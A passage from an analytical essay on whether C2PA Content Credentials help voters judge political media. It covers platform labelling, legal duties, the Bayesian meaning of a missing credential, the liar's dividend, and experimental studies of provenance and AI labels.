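Platforms have generally tried harder to label AI content than to show the history of genuine footage, but YouTube uses Content Credentials to mark some videos as captured with a camera. LinkedIn puts a "cr" pin on images and videos with valid credentials, and users can click it to see the tool and the certificate's owner. But LinkedIn strips the credential from the image it displays, so users can't check a downloaded copy independently. Young and colleagues recommend that platforms let users download the complete credential.

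Membership of C2PA is a poor guide to what a platform does. Instagram did worst in Indicator's test, although its owner, Meta, helps to run the coalition. When TikTok joined the steering committee in July 2026, C2PA (2026) credited it with labelling more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, using Content Credentials, watermarks and creators' own declarations. That total does not show how many of the items TikTok identified through credentials, or how many AI-made videos it missed.

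Displaying a label can also annoy the people who post on a platform. Meta once labelled images as made by AI if their metadata indicated it. Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs they had edited in Photoshop, and Meta changed it to the vaguer "AI Info", according to The Verge. A platform that shows nothing avoids such complaints, and it loses little as long as users don't expect credentials. But IPTC argues that platforms would benefit too, because a reliable signal of origin would make moderation easier.

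### The viewer's screen

Users do not see Content Credentials by default, according to IPTC's July guide, and have to install a browser extension to see the "cr" pin across the web. Google Photos summarizes credentials under "How this was made", in a panel that the user has to open. Google says a default Pixel 10 photograph appears there as "Media captured with a camera".

Chrome could change this more than any other product, because it is the most widely used browser. Google announced a plan in May under which a user would select or circle an image and ask Gemini whether AI had made it. That is much easier than saving a file and finding a validator, but it still helps only a voter who already has doubts. Google also said that Instagram would begin to use C2PA to label media captured by cameras. If Meta does this, people will see information about genuine pictures without having to ask. Meta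 had not answered Weatherbed's questions about the plan.

### Legal duties

Governments have started to require some of what companies promised. The EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark generated content in a machine-readable form. As originally adopted, the Act applied this duty from August 2026, and in October OpenAI extended its marking to text in the EU to comply. The EU's code of practice recommends combining a watermark with signed metadata.

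California's rules cover more of the chain, with requirements for AI generators, for large platforms from January 2027, and for makers of capture devices from 2028. The Washington Post reported that platforms will have to make "conspicuously available" any information that could indicate whether AI generated or altered an item. This should put pressure on the platforms that ignored such information in the tests.

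Rules about AI output do little for the woman's video. A duty to mark AI output can help expose the fabricated clip if its maker used a compliant generator and left the marks in place. But it gives her phone's manufacturer no reason to support signing and her newspaper no reason to preserve a signature. A platform could also meet a demand for AI labels by reading the credential on upload, storing only the fact that AI made the item, and discarding the rest. That would be enough to label a fake, but a voter who wanted to know who published the official video and how it had been cut would need the whole record.

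小寺 observes that people once expected signatures to expose fakes, but that signing genuine media has proved the harder problem. In California's new law, the device rules come closest to addressing this problem. Their effect will be gradual because people keep their phones for years. Many bystanders who film rallies in the 2028 campaign will probably use phones made before the rules began.

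## What a missing credential does and does not show

Older phones will keep producing genuine recordings without credentials for years, but under premise 4, a viewer can still learn something from a missing credential. Whether that is true depends on how often the supposed source signs its media and how often its credentials survive.

### The inference in numbers

Let *s* be the share of genuine items that reach viewers with a credential, and *f* the share of fakes that do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives:

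odds after seeing no credential = odds before × (1 − *s*) / (1 − *f*)

The odds are the chance that the item is genuine divided by the chance that it is fake, so even odds mean a 50 per cent chance that it is genuine.

In this example, a voter starts with even odds that a video is genuine and then finds that it has no credential. No fake carries a credential (*f* = 0). If the video seems to come from a bystander, and 1 per cent of bystanders' videos arrive with credentials, the voter should multiply the odds by 0.99, which leaves the chance that the video is genuine at about 50 per cent. If the video arrives by email in the name of a government office, and 94 per cent of the office's releases arrive with credentials, the multiplier is 0.06 and the chance falls to about 6 per cent.

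The table adds three variations. All the numbers are illustrative, and for the office's video "genuine" means only that the office released it.

| Video without a credential | *s* | *f* | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander's video | 0.01 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Video emailed in the name of an office that signs nearly everything | 0.94 | 0 | 50% | 6% |
| The same video on a platform that strips four in five credentials | 0.19 | 0 | 50% | 45% |
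| The emailed video, when other evidence already favours it | 0.94 | 0 | 90% | 35% |
| Bystander's video, when 30% of fakes still carry an AI generator's credential | 0.01 | 0.30 | 50% | 59% |

The third row shows that the office's own diligence isn't enough. A voter who sees the video on social media learns very little from the missing credential, because the platform would probably have removed the credential even if the video had one.

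In the last row, the missing credential makes the video slightly more likely to be genuine. This can happen because AI companies sign their output far more consistently than phone makers do, so a careless fake may be more likely to have a credential than a real recording. But a forger who wants to deceive voters will remove the credential, so *f* is probably close to zero for the fakes that matter most in an election.

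A missing credential is informative only when the supposed source is known to sign its media and the file came by a route that preserves credentials. C2PA's answer of "Maybe" is right for media in general. An office that wants voters to distrust unsigned releases has to tell them what it signs and then sign all of it. Arizona's warning that some official media would lack credentials was honest, but it left voters with little reason to doubt an unsigned photograph.

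### Would universal signing make silence suspicious?

Supporters of signing could reply that *s* will rise, and that once it is high enough, anyone with honest media will have to sign. Economists who study disclosure have a similar argument, known as unravelling.

Suppose five campaigns each publish a clip of their candidate answering the same question. The clips contain 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 per cent of the answer, and a credential would show each clip's percentage. If no campaign attaches one, voters can only assume the average, 60 per cent, for every clip. The two campaigns with the fullest clips then gain by attaching credentials. The average for the remaining three is 40 per cent, so the campaign that kept 60 per cent gains by attaching one too. The average then falls to 30 per cent, so the campaign that kept 40 per cent also attaches one. Only the 20 per cent clip is left without a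 credential, and voters can correctly infer that it is the least complete.

No law forced the first four campaigns to disclose anything. But the argument needs several conditions:

- Everyone can attach a credential at little cost, and voters know this.
- The credential accurately shows what voters care about.
- It reaches the voters, who notice when one is missing.
- It reveals nothing else that the signer needs to hide.

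Campaigns could meet the first and last conditions fairly easily, but they may not meet the second, since an editor can make a cut in a program that doesn't record it. Witnesses have more trouble. Someone with an eight-year-old phone may be unable to sign a recording at all. An employee who films a candidate at a private meeting may fear that the time and place in the credential will identify them. A dissident may fear prison, and so may have the best reason to leave a credential off a genuine recording.

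Even widespread signing would not remove this problem. If 90 per cent of genuine recordings came from devices that sign, 90 per cent of those users left signing on, and 95 per cent of the credentials survived, *s* would be about 0.77. At even odds, an unsigned recording would have about a 19 per cent chance of being genuine. If only 20 per cent of credentials survived, *s* would be about 0.16 and the chance would be about 46 per cent. Platforms that strip credentials therefore reduce suspicion of witnesses whose recordings are unsigned, but they do so by making everyone's signatures less useful.

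The 19 per cent figure is an average over all kinds of witnesses. Among dissidents who never sign, *s* is zero, and a missing credential should not change the odds. But a viewer who sees a clip from an anonymous account usually can't tell whether a dissident posted it, and a forger can pretend to be one. The viewer may reason correctly from the average and still disbelieve a truthful witness.

### Privacy and exclusion

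*Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review by the US research group World Privacy Forum with technical work completed in May 2025, reports a fear that C2PA will penalize media without credentials and the people who make them. Some of the exclusion is commercial. One camera maker planned to offer signing only to selected media outlets, which would need a separate licence. An electoral researcher who had used C2PA on an election observation mission expected that even signed media would leave viewers confused and distrustful if a validator did not recognize the signer's certificate and warned that the origin was "unknown".

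The review goes further and argues that C2PA's own trust model treats a missing signature as a sign of untrustworthiness. Its main example is weak support, because it shows a history in which one step is marked "invalid" for having an untrusted signer, not for lacking a credential. C2PA's later deployment guidance is better evidence, since it recommends caution when a credential is missing.

Signing media raises privacy concerns. An election technology expert quoted by World Privacy Forum warned of "the threat of persecution through metadata", which can identify a particular smartphone and its owner. C2PA's own assessment of possible harms describes a government that issues digital certificates to all its citizens. If software required those certificates for signing, the government could use them to suppress speech or persecute journalists.

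To protect privacy, C2PA says that signing should be optional and that a program should get the creator's clear consent before it collects data. It also permits redaction and has removed people's names from the core standard. According to the review, C2PA can recommend these protections but can't force every product to adopt them.

The first answer also conflicts with the unravelling argument. An employee can freely decline to sign only if viewers don't distrust a recording because it lacks a credential. If unravelling worked perfectly, viewers would give an unsigned recording no credence, so the employee would have to sign to be believed. C2PA therefore cannot fully support both a strong inference from a missing credential and a free choice about signing. Redaction and nameless signing reduce the conflict by letting some frightened witnesses sign safely, but they don't help a witness whose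 phone can't sign.

### How absence helps a liar

Suppose a guest at a fundraising dinner records the candidate telling donors that the county hospital will have to close. The recording is genuine, but the guest's phone didn't sign it. The candidate replies, "We sign all our videos. This one has no credential, so it is a fake."

The candidate may be telling the truth about the campaign's videos, and anyone with a validator can confirm that the recording has no credential. But the campaign's signing rate does not apply to a guest's phone. With the figures above, a voter who accepts the candidate's reasoning will put the chance that the recording is genuine at 6 per cent instead of 50. The false denial is more persuasive because the campaign signs its own videos diligently.

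Grohmann, Halle and Appel's *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* credits Chesney and Citron with naming this kind of benefit the "liar's dividend" in 2019. Three groups of researchers have since tested whether false claims of fakery work. None of them mentioned credentials to participants, so their results are only indirect evidence about the candidate's reply.

#### Support after a scandal

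Schiff and colleagues ran the largest test, five online experiments with 15,287 American adults in total. Grohmann and colleagues set out to re-examine the results. Each participant read or watched an account of a real embarrassing statement by one of four politicians no longer in office, two from each party. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response, while others read a false denial written by the researchers. One version of the denial said that nobody can tell what is true any more, and the other blamed political opponents.

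When participants had read a written report, the two denials raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations compared with no response. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from about 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. Even supporters of the other party became more favourable. When participants had watched a video, the denials raised support in only one of four comparisons, by 0.14 standard deviations. In that comparison, the politician blamed opponents just after the 2022 midterms.

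#### A false fact-check

*It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (Hameleers and Marquart, 2023) tested an accusation from a third party. Dutch adults watched a genuine video of Frans Timmermans, then a member of the European Commission, speaking about climate policy. Some then read a fabricated fact-check saying either that the video contained inaccurate claims or that it was a deepfake made by the climate lobby. Others saw the fact-check only three days later or not at all. In total, 788 people completed both rounds.

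Both fact-checks made the video less credible, and the effect was still there after three days. Participants found the deepfake accusation less believable than the accusation of inaccuracy, but it reduced the video's credibility about as much. In a pretest with 108 people, the video's average credibility on a seven-point scale was 4.37 without a fact-check, 3.84 after the accusation of inaccuracy and 3.78 after the deepfake accusation. In the main experiment, support for the climate policy did not change. The video lost the most credibility there among people who considered climate change urgent, so agreeing with the speaker did not prevent the loss.

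Some of the measured differences may be due to chance. Two of the groups that had not yet seen any fact-check already differed significantly in how credible they found the video, although they had been treated identically until then.

Of the three studies, this one is the most relevant to missing credentials. A screenshot of a validator's "no Content Credential found" result looks official, as the false fact-check did, but the result is true. If viewers mistake it for a judgment about whether the video is authentic, it could do similar damage.

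#### Denial compared with apology

Grohmann and colleagues suspected that video had become easier to discredit. In early 2024 they showed a German sample one of two genuine clips of American politicians slurring their words, and said the politician was allegedly drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologized or called the video a deepfake. After excluding careless answers, the researchers had 182 participants, most of them students.

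Participants who read the deepfake claim rated the two politicians' leadership at 4.39 and 4.07 out of 7, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 among those who read the apology. The claim also made participants more likely to think the video had been manipulated, though on average they were fairly undecided.

This seems to contradict the American finding that falsely denying a video doesn't help a politician, but the two studies made different comparisons. Schiff and colleagues compared denying a video with saying nothing, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with apologizing, which amounts to admitting the misconduct. A politician could therefore do better by denying than by apologizing, but no better than by saying nothing. There is a hint of this in the German results, where belief that the video was manipulated explained only 0.20 of the 1.22-point difference in leadership ratings, about a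 sixth. Much of the rest may have arisen because apologizing lowered the ratings.

Other differences could matter too. The German participants could not vote for either politician and mostly did not know the scandals, whereas about half of the American study's videos were somewhat familiar to its participants. The public has also learned more about deepfakes. In the American experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of them fell from 22 per cent in February 2021 to 8 per cent in November 2022. That share is probably much lower now, so the older finding that video is hard to deny may no longer hold.

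The findings on wider effects are more consistent. False denials did not generally lower trust in the media in either the American or the German experiments. The candidate at the dinner could probably cast some doubt on the recording, but the evidence doesn't show that a single denial makes voters distrust everything else.

A candidate who wants to discredit a genuine photograph can point to its missing credential and also look for a detector that wrongly identifies it as AI-generated. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested five detectors for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Together, the tools misclassified authentic images as AI-generated 13.33 per cent of the time, and one did so 40 per cent of the time. A campaign could try all five on the photograph and publish only the result it liked.

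### Checking media that has no credential

An archivist who can't presume that a record is authentic turns to verification, and a reporter with the dinner recording can do much the same:

| Archival method | Newsroom equivalent | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the record with another copy | Ask the guest for the original file and look for the earliest post | Whether someone shortened or altered the copy |
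| Look in the register of incoming material | Keep the messages that came with the file | Who sent it, and when |
| Study the audit trail | Ask everyone who handled the file what they did to it | Where an alteration could have occurred |
| Commission a forensic analysis | Send the file to a specialist in manipulated media | Whether it shows signs of editing or AI |
| Ask a trusted third party to testify | Find other guests, or a second recording | Whether the candidate said it |

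The last method is often the most useful for political media, because it concerns the event as well as the file. If two guests who sat at different tables remember the same sentence, their accounts are good evidence even if the recording is poor. Bystanders' videos from several positions provided similar evidence in Minneapolis.

Verification can also prove that something is fake, which a missing credential cannot. In 2025 a picture appeared to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker charged in a corruption case, in Portugal. RNZ (2025) reports that the news agency AFP traced it to a web developer in the Philippines, who said he had made it "for fun" with Google's image generator. By then it had more than a million views. A confession from a picture's maker is much stronger evidence than a detector's estimate, but getting one requires finding the maker.

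A newspaper's work differs from an archive's because it has days rather than years to check a recording, and because it can learn the guest's name and keep it secret. The short deadline means it may have to publish before settling every doubt and explain which ones remain. If it is satisfied, it can sign its own copy of the recording, which is probably the best protection for a witness who cannot safely sign.

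Voters have fewer options. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, recommends established fact-checking practices in *How to Detect and Guard Against Deceptive AI-Generated Election Information* (2024). In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, also written for the institute, Ahmed (2026) says voters should be sceptical of any photo or clip about voting that has no clear source, and should get information about casting a ballot from a local or county election office. This works well for a clip announcing that a polling place has closed, because the voter can check the claim without deciding whether the clip is real. It doesn't help with a clip of a candidate talking at dinner, because no office can confirm what the candidate said.

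Many voters will ask a chatbot instead. Between February and August 2026, Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center used AI tools to produce false election images, video and audio, including a picture of someone stuffing mail ballots into a drop box. They then asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic. Most of the chatbots answered incorrectly, even about images they had generated themselves. The chatbots were good at rejecting false written claims about elections, so a voter who had found them reliable on text might trust them too much on pictures.

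The chatbots still failed in a follow-up test after California's AI Transparency Act took effect. Ahmed's *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (2026) reports that they failed because most chatbots don't look for the digital labels the law requires. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* examined thirteen AI companies and concluded that the separate detection tools they must now provide also need improvement.

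Chatbots also do badly with genuine photographs. In 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave seven chatbots ten pictures by photojournalists, and RNZ reports that all seven failed to identify the pictures' provenance correctly. Newer models may do better, but the Brennan Center's 2026 results are a reason not to assume so.

A chatbot that finds no label, like a voter who finds no credential, should usually answer that it can't tell whether an image is authentic. Google's AI mode instead called the fabricated picture of Co authentic, according to NDTV's *When AI Tries to Identify AI*. Chatbots can be more useful after a person has checked the image. When Full Fact published an article debunking AI-generated images of Earth, Grok and one Gemini model used it to correct their answers, but two other Gemini models still gave wrong ones.

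## Whether credentials change how audiences judge political content

Suppose the local newspaper signs the woman's rally video, the platform preserves the credential, and a voter scrolling through a feed sees the video with a small "cr" icon in the corner. Premise 5 concerns what happens next. Researchers can measure four outcomes, which studies often run together:

- *Noticing:* the voter sees the icon and perhaps opens it.
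- *Understanding:* the voter knows that the credential covers who signed the file and what they recorded about it, but not whether the video gives a fair account of the speech.
- *Trust:* the voter thinks better of the video or the newspaper.
- *Discernment:* the voter gets better at telling true claims from false ones.

Only discernment, the ability to tell genuine content from fake, bears directly on authenticity, because a voter who trusts everything more will also trust fakes more. Suppose a voter judges ten genuine videos and ten fakes, and makes eight mistakes by accepting only five genuine videos and three fakes. If the voter accepts seven genuine videos and five fakes when credentials are displayed, trust has risen but the number of mistakes is still eight.

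Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgments, separates the two effects. Write *H* for the share of genuine items that a person accepts, *F* for the share of fakes, and *z* for the function that converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve:

- discernment: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- caution: *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

In the example, *d′* stays at 0.52 while *c* falls from 0.26 to −0.26, so the voter has only become less cautious. If the voter had accepted seven genuine videos and three fakes, *d′* would have risen to 1.05.

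### Belief in honest and deceptive posts

*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) tested credentials on both true and false claims. In the study, 595 people in the US and UK judged nine posts in an imitation Twitter feed, first without credentials and then with them. Five posts were honest, two combined several pictures to deceive, and two paired unedited media with a false claim. Participants rated their agreement with each claim on a five-point scale.

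Three of the nine posts were "national", a category that included political content, but the researchers did not compare supporters of different parties. Participants had help finding the credentials. Before the second round they saw a picture guide to the icon, and the survey scrolled to each post and highlighted it. They still had to click to read the file's history.

About half the participants saw only intact credentials. The others also saw some that the feed marked "incomplete", meaning someone had made an edit without recording it, or "invalid", meaning someone had tampered with the record. The researchers deliberately left these labels unexplained, as a platform might. The table gives the average change in belief between the two rounds. The last column shows the change in the gap between belief in true claims and belief in false ones.

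| Credential | True claims | False claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, in a feed where all were intact | +0.02 | −0.35 | +0.37 |
| Intact, in a feed where some were not | +0.20 | −0.25 | +0.45 |
| Incomplete | −0.45 | −0.86 | +0.41 |
| Invalid | −1.24 | −0.57 | −0.67 |

Intact credentials improved discernment by a little under half a point. Most of the gain came from the composites, whose history included the original pictures, and belief in them fell by 0.82 to 0.92 points. Participants' judgments were no more accurate across the unedited posts, some of which had a false claim attached. The credential helped when a file's history exposed the deception, but the maker of the fabricated rally clip would probably remove that history.

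Invalid credentials did the most damage to an honest post. The table's rows cover different posts, so they are not strictly comparable, but Feng and colleagues also compared reactions to the same news article in different feeds. The change in belief was 1.16 points worse among participants who saw the article marked "invalid" than among those who saw it with an intact credential. The Arizona photograph, which failed validation after a year even though nobody had altered it, could lose credibility in the same way.

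Participants rated their understanding of the credentials at 4.11 out of 5, but their comments suggest that they misunderstood them. One proposed replacing "incomplete credentials" with "unreliable source", and another wanted green for trustworthy pictures and red for untrustworthy ones. Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the credibility of the provenance record with the credibility of the content. The researchers also tried three icon designs and four names, including "Content Credentials" and "Content History", but these made no measurable difference.

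The study's design probably overstates the effect of credentials somewhat. The same people judged the same posts twice, and the only change was a new icon that the researchers had just pointed out, so some may have revised their answers because they thought they were supposed to.

### Trust in news outlets

*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, published by Trattner, Forstner and colleagues in May 2026, reports a much larger experiment, which measured trust. It surveyed 6,114 adults in the US, the UK and Norway in late 2024. Each participant saw six news article previews, three from an outlet that the public in their country trusts and three from one it trusts less (in the UK, BBC News and The Sun). Under each picture was either no label, a Content Credentials logo, a short panel with details such as the source, date and place, or a full panel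 that also described edits and how the outlet had verified the picture.

The table shows the average gain over no label, on seven-point scales. "Clarity" is how clear participants found details such as who made the picture and when.

| Label | Clarity | Credibility of the pictures | Trust in the outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo only | +0.37 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| Short panel | +1.51 | +0.54 | +0.29 |
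| Full panel | +2.01 | +0.77 | +0.50 |

Trust in the outlets averaged about 3.9 without a label, so a gain of half a point is worthwhile for a publisher. The logo alone raised trust little, and not at all in the US. This matters because LinkedIn displays only a small logo until a user clicks on it.

The experiment can't show whether credentials improve discernment, because every picture was a real stock or news photograph. It also had little to do with politics, since Trattner and colleagues chose neutral stories about finance and economics to avoid polarization, with one slightly polarizing article for each outlet. Participants didn't have to find the label, which was already open beneath the picture. Before they rated the outlet, they also answered questions about whether the picture's creator, source, date and edits were clear.

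Two details of the method make the rise in trust less encouraging. Where a picture's history was not public, the researchers supplied some of the information themselves, and they used the same placeholder text about edits throughout. Participants could not tell, and their trust rose anyway. A dishonest publisher could presumably get the same benefit from an invented history. The credibility measure also combined ratings of how accurate, fair and unbiased the outlet's pictures were. A photographer's name and a date are not evidence that a picture is unbiased, yet participants who saw such details rated the pictures as more credible. The full panel's statement about verification gave them a better reason, but it came from the outlet's journalists and did not depend on the signature.

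The BBC's own results are more modest. *Media Provenance* (Bevan, Earnshaw and colleagues, 2024), a conference paper by staff of the BBC and Media Cluster Norway, describes the effect on trust as "primarily neutral", with some increases. People who did not use the BBC trusted its content more when it came with provenance information. Without this information, people trusted pictures from members of the public most, then stock images, then the BBC's editorial images, but they trusted all three equally when it was included.

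The BBC ran a live trial on its news website, adding an expandable panel under pictures and videos that its verification team had checked. Some of this content was political, including a report on gangs in Haiti demanding the prime minister's resignation. Trattner and colleagues cite a BBC finding that credentials on the website increased trust among 83 per cent of participants, and that 96 per cent found them useful. If these figures come from the live trial, they describe people who were already curious about the picture, because the BBC collected feedback from users who had interacted with the panel. The panel also listed the journalists' checks, so its effect is a poor guide to the effect of a signature from a phone or a campaign.

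Research Live's *Trust in news media could be boosted by including image provenance* reports a more optimistic account from BBC researchers, who told a market research conference that information about a picture's source can boost readers' trust. Both accounts can be right if this information raises trust among only some readers.

### Noticing the credential

Nobody points out the icon to voters in an ordinary feed. A few participants in Feng and colleagues' study said they would have missed it without the picture guide. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) discussed AI labels with 18 people in the US and EU, many of whom had never noticed such labels on platforms that already used them.

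A label attracts the eye when it is beside a picture someone is studying. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people looking at real and AI-generated faces. Some faces had no label, and others had a correct or incorrect label attributing them to AI or to a human. Participants' eyes paused more often but more briefly on labelled faces, and they did not look at them for longer overall. Incorrect labels also produced a stronger brain response of a kind researchers associate with reassessing what one sees. The faces were not political, and participants in a laboratory have little else to look at.

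Low attention would shrink every effect in these studies. If a full panel raises trust by 0.5 points among those who read it, and 4 per cent of users open it, the average gain across all users is 0.02 points. Those who open it may also need it least, since they already wonder where pictures come from.

### Labels for AI-generated content

Platforms more often show voters an AI label than a file's full history, even when the information comes from a Content Credential. Experiments on AI labels are therefore relevant, although they can't show how people react to a provenance record attached to genuine footage.

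In an early experiment comparing negative and positive labels, *This photograph has been altered*, Shen, Kasra and O'Brien (2021) showed 2,440 people doctored news photographs on social and political issues. Participants rated a photograph's credibility at 3.69 out of 5 when it had no label, 2.53 when a prominent dial marked it "Altered", and 3.72 when the dial falsely marked it "Un-altered". People seemed to assume that news photographs were genuine, so the "Un-altered" label had little effect.

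That assumption may have weakened since. Participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' study rejected true claims more readily than they accepted false ones (average *c* = 0.47). A signature confirming that a camera recorded the rally might therefore help the woman's video more today than it would have in 2021.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues surveyed 1,354 people in the US and EU. Each participant had to decide whether they believed each of 24 posts, which paired true and false claims equally often with AI-generated and human-made images. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels on all the AI images, and in the last group a third of the labels were wrong or missing. The labels were in plain view. Topics ranged from politics to lifestyle, but the researchers avoided posts that clearly leaned left or right.

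Compared with the group that saw no labels, participants in the other two groups

- believed fewer false claims with AI images, as intended;
- believed fewer true claims with AI images;
- believed more false claims with human-made images;
- judged true claims with human-made images about the same.

The intended benefit was small. Participants rejected false claims 84.9 per cent of the time when the accompanying AI image had a label and 82.1 per cent when it did not. Overall discernment was slightly lower with labels, at a *d′* of 0.41 compared with 0.47, though the difference was only just statistically significant. Participants treated the label as a sign that the claim was false instead of thinking harder about it. They still did so when some labels were wrong, so they believed more of the false claims whose AI images wrongly lacked labels.

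The third result on that list is troubling for politics. When some posts carry warnings, people tend to believe the others more, apparently because they assume someone has checked them. Pennycook and colleagues demonstrated this "implied truth effect" with warnings about false news, and according to Mitrevska and colleagues it persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest it as one explanation for their result, and another is that AI labels distract people from older kinds of deception. Either way, a real but outdated clip, such as the Pennsylvania statement about voter registrations that resurfaced in 2026, could become more believable because the feed around it labels AI images.

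If credentials show that some recordings came from a camera, viewers may start to doubt recordings without them. Feng and colleagues found that intact credentials looked slightly more reliable, by less than a tenth of a point, when other posts in the feed had defective ones. But every post in their second round had a credential of some kind, so they could not measure how viewers judge a genuine video without one.

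#### Belief and political opinion

A label that makes people doubt an item may not weaken its political effect. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) tested this in mid-2024 with a random sample of 3,861 British adults. Everyone had to read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, it ended with an icon and a sentence attributing the article to ChatGPT.

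The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. It had no significant effect on support for the policy or on general concern about misinformation. The drop in perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between articles that argued for the policy and articles that gave both sides. The drop was only about 0.08 points among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, compared with about 0.24 among the others. This suggests that the drop came partly from unfamiliarity and may be smaller now.

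The limited effect is reassuring for anyone who fears that labels will spread distrust, but less so for the target of a fabricated video. Wang and colleagues found that the label changed people's opinions of the article but not of the policy, which is consistent with Cailin O'Connor's warning that negative feelings can persist after people learn that an advertisement is synthetic. The support is weak, though, because opinions on basic income may be too settled for one article to change. None of the experiments on labels described here measured a politician's reputation, so they can't show how often a disclosure would undo the harm when voters notice and believe it.

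Labels that explain how something was made, such as Content Credentials, may also be too mild to stop it from spreading. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026), a study of a more detailed kind of AI disclosure, summarizes work by Wittenberg and colleagues, who found that such labels and explicit warnings about misleading content both reduced belief in misleading posts, but that a label about AI origin alone barely affected whether people intended to engage with the posts.

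### Partisanship and trust in the signer

A campaign's signature might reassure its supporters and put off its opponents. If belief rises by half a point among supporters and falls by half a point in an equally large group of opponents, the average effect is zero even though both groups reacted.

The experiments give little direct evidence on whether credentials change how audiences judge political content. Trattner and colleagues found no significant difference in how labels affected people on the left and right, but their stories were mostly about finance and the signers were news outlets. Feng and colleagues included some political posts but did not analyse party, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues avoided partisan posts. None of these experiments tested political media signed by a candidate, party or government, so they do not show how voters would respond to it.

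There is better evidence that political attitudes affect how people judge pictures in general. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, people found a photograph more credible if they supported the cause it seemed to favour. Each extra point of support on the attitude scale went with a rise of 0.20 points in credibility. The "Altered" label lowered credibility by 1.16 points, so it mattered much more than a modest difference in attitude. But the researchers attributed the label to software, experts or other internet users, rather than to a named source that a partisan might reject.

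Archivists have studied the same problem from the viewer's side. *User perspectives of trust* (Oliver, 2018), produced for InterPARES Trust, a later InterPARES project, reports a study in which 87 online workers rated the trustworthiness of five pictures, some digitally altered, and explained their ratings. Only one picture was political, an unaltered photograph of Vladimir Putin. The others included a shark and an 1895 train wreck. Below each picture, participants saw a museum's name, Facebook's name or no source.

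Participants' explanations fell into four groups: how the picture looked, what it showed, where it came from, and what they already knew. The researchers had defined trustworthiness as accurate representation, but some participants judged the subject of the picture instead. One wrote, "All wild animals are untrustworthy." A reputable source did not consistently persuade participants that a picture was trustworthy.

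The study was small and the report gives no effect sizes, but the confusion it describes would be serious in politics. A voter who considers the candidate a liar might call the woman's video untrustworthy, even after accepting that she filmed it and that nobody has changed it. A credential can't correct that judgment, because the voter is judging the candidate's honesty rather than the video's authenticity.

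LeeYouk found a similar separation between approving of a disclosure and trusting what the post depicted, using more political material. Fifteen viewers each examined nine posts about the US–Iran conflict, with varying disclosures of how the creators had used AI. Those who approved of a disclosure did not consistently trust the post's content. The sample is too small to show how common this response is, and the viewers knew they were there to assess the posts.

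Prior trust in the outlet only modestly changed the effect of labels. Trattner and colleagues found that less trusted outlets gained slightly more, by 0.053 points for each step up in label detail. From no label to the full panel, this adds up to about 0.16 points, or 15 per cent of the 1.05-point gap between the two groups of outlets. This contradicts the idea that people only reward a signature from a source they already trust. But many voters distrust the other party more than people distrust a tabloid covering the economy, so the result may not predict how a Republican would respond to a Democratic campaign's signature.

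### Two readings of the evidence

Supporters of credentials can read these results as evidence that publishers benefit from openness. Outlets that disclosed more about their pictures earned more trust in three countries and across the political spectrum. If signing earns trust, more publishers will sign, and readers will get information they can use to identify bad publishers. Even The Sun, which only 15 per cent of the British public trusts, would have a reason to show where its pictures come from.

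The same results can also mean that viewers confuse provenance with truth. Feng and colleagues' participants doubted an honest news picture because its provenance record was defective. Höltervennhoff and colleagues' participants took "AI-generated" to mean false, and Trattner and colleagues' participants rated pictures as fairer when they came with more details. On this reading, a campaign could sign its forty-second video, display a full and accurate panel, and make viewers more confident in a promise the candidate did not make.

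The second reading has better support so far, at least as an account of what viewers understand. Every kind of outlet gained from openness, and the researchers supplied some of the details themselves, so the details don't seem to have helped people tell reliable outlets from unreliable ones. Openness would have deserved a reward if they had. Disclosure can also reduce trust. LeeYouk cites thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether or not the disclosure was voluntary. A campaign that honestly records its use of an AI tool to sharpen a picture might therefore be trusted less than one that edits in a program without C2PA support.

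The best evidence for the optimistic side comes from Feng and colleagues' composites, where viewers who could see the original pictures made better judgments. The campaign's official video would be a similar case if its panel showed that the phone recording ran for three minutes and that the campaign's editor had cut a sentence in half. These experiments could not show whether voters would read that far in a real feed.

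### A field experiment

Testing the two readings requires true and false items, political signers, and viewers who have to notice the credential themselves. Ofcom's *Helping Users Assess Content Online* (2026) is a useful starting point for the first requirement. The British regulator had 6,000 adults judge a feed of ten true posts and five false ones, so it could measure both belief in false posts and disbelief in true ones. But people judging a feed in a survey are still prompted to pay attention.

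A platform could run the experiment during the last six weeks of a campaign, in these steps:

1. Campaigns from both main parties, and several newsrooms, agree to sign everything they post. Without this step there would be too few signed items to study.
2. The platform randomly assigns consenting users to one of four displays: no credential, a small icon, an open panel, or the same panel with a sentence explaining that a signature does not show that the content is true.
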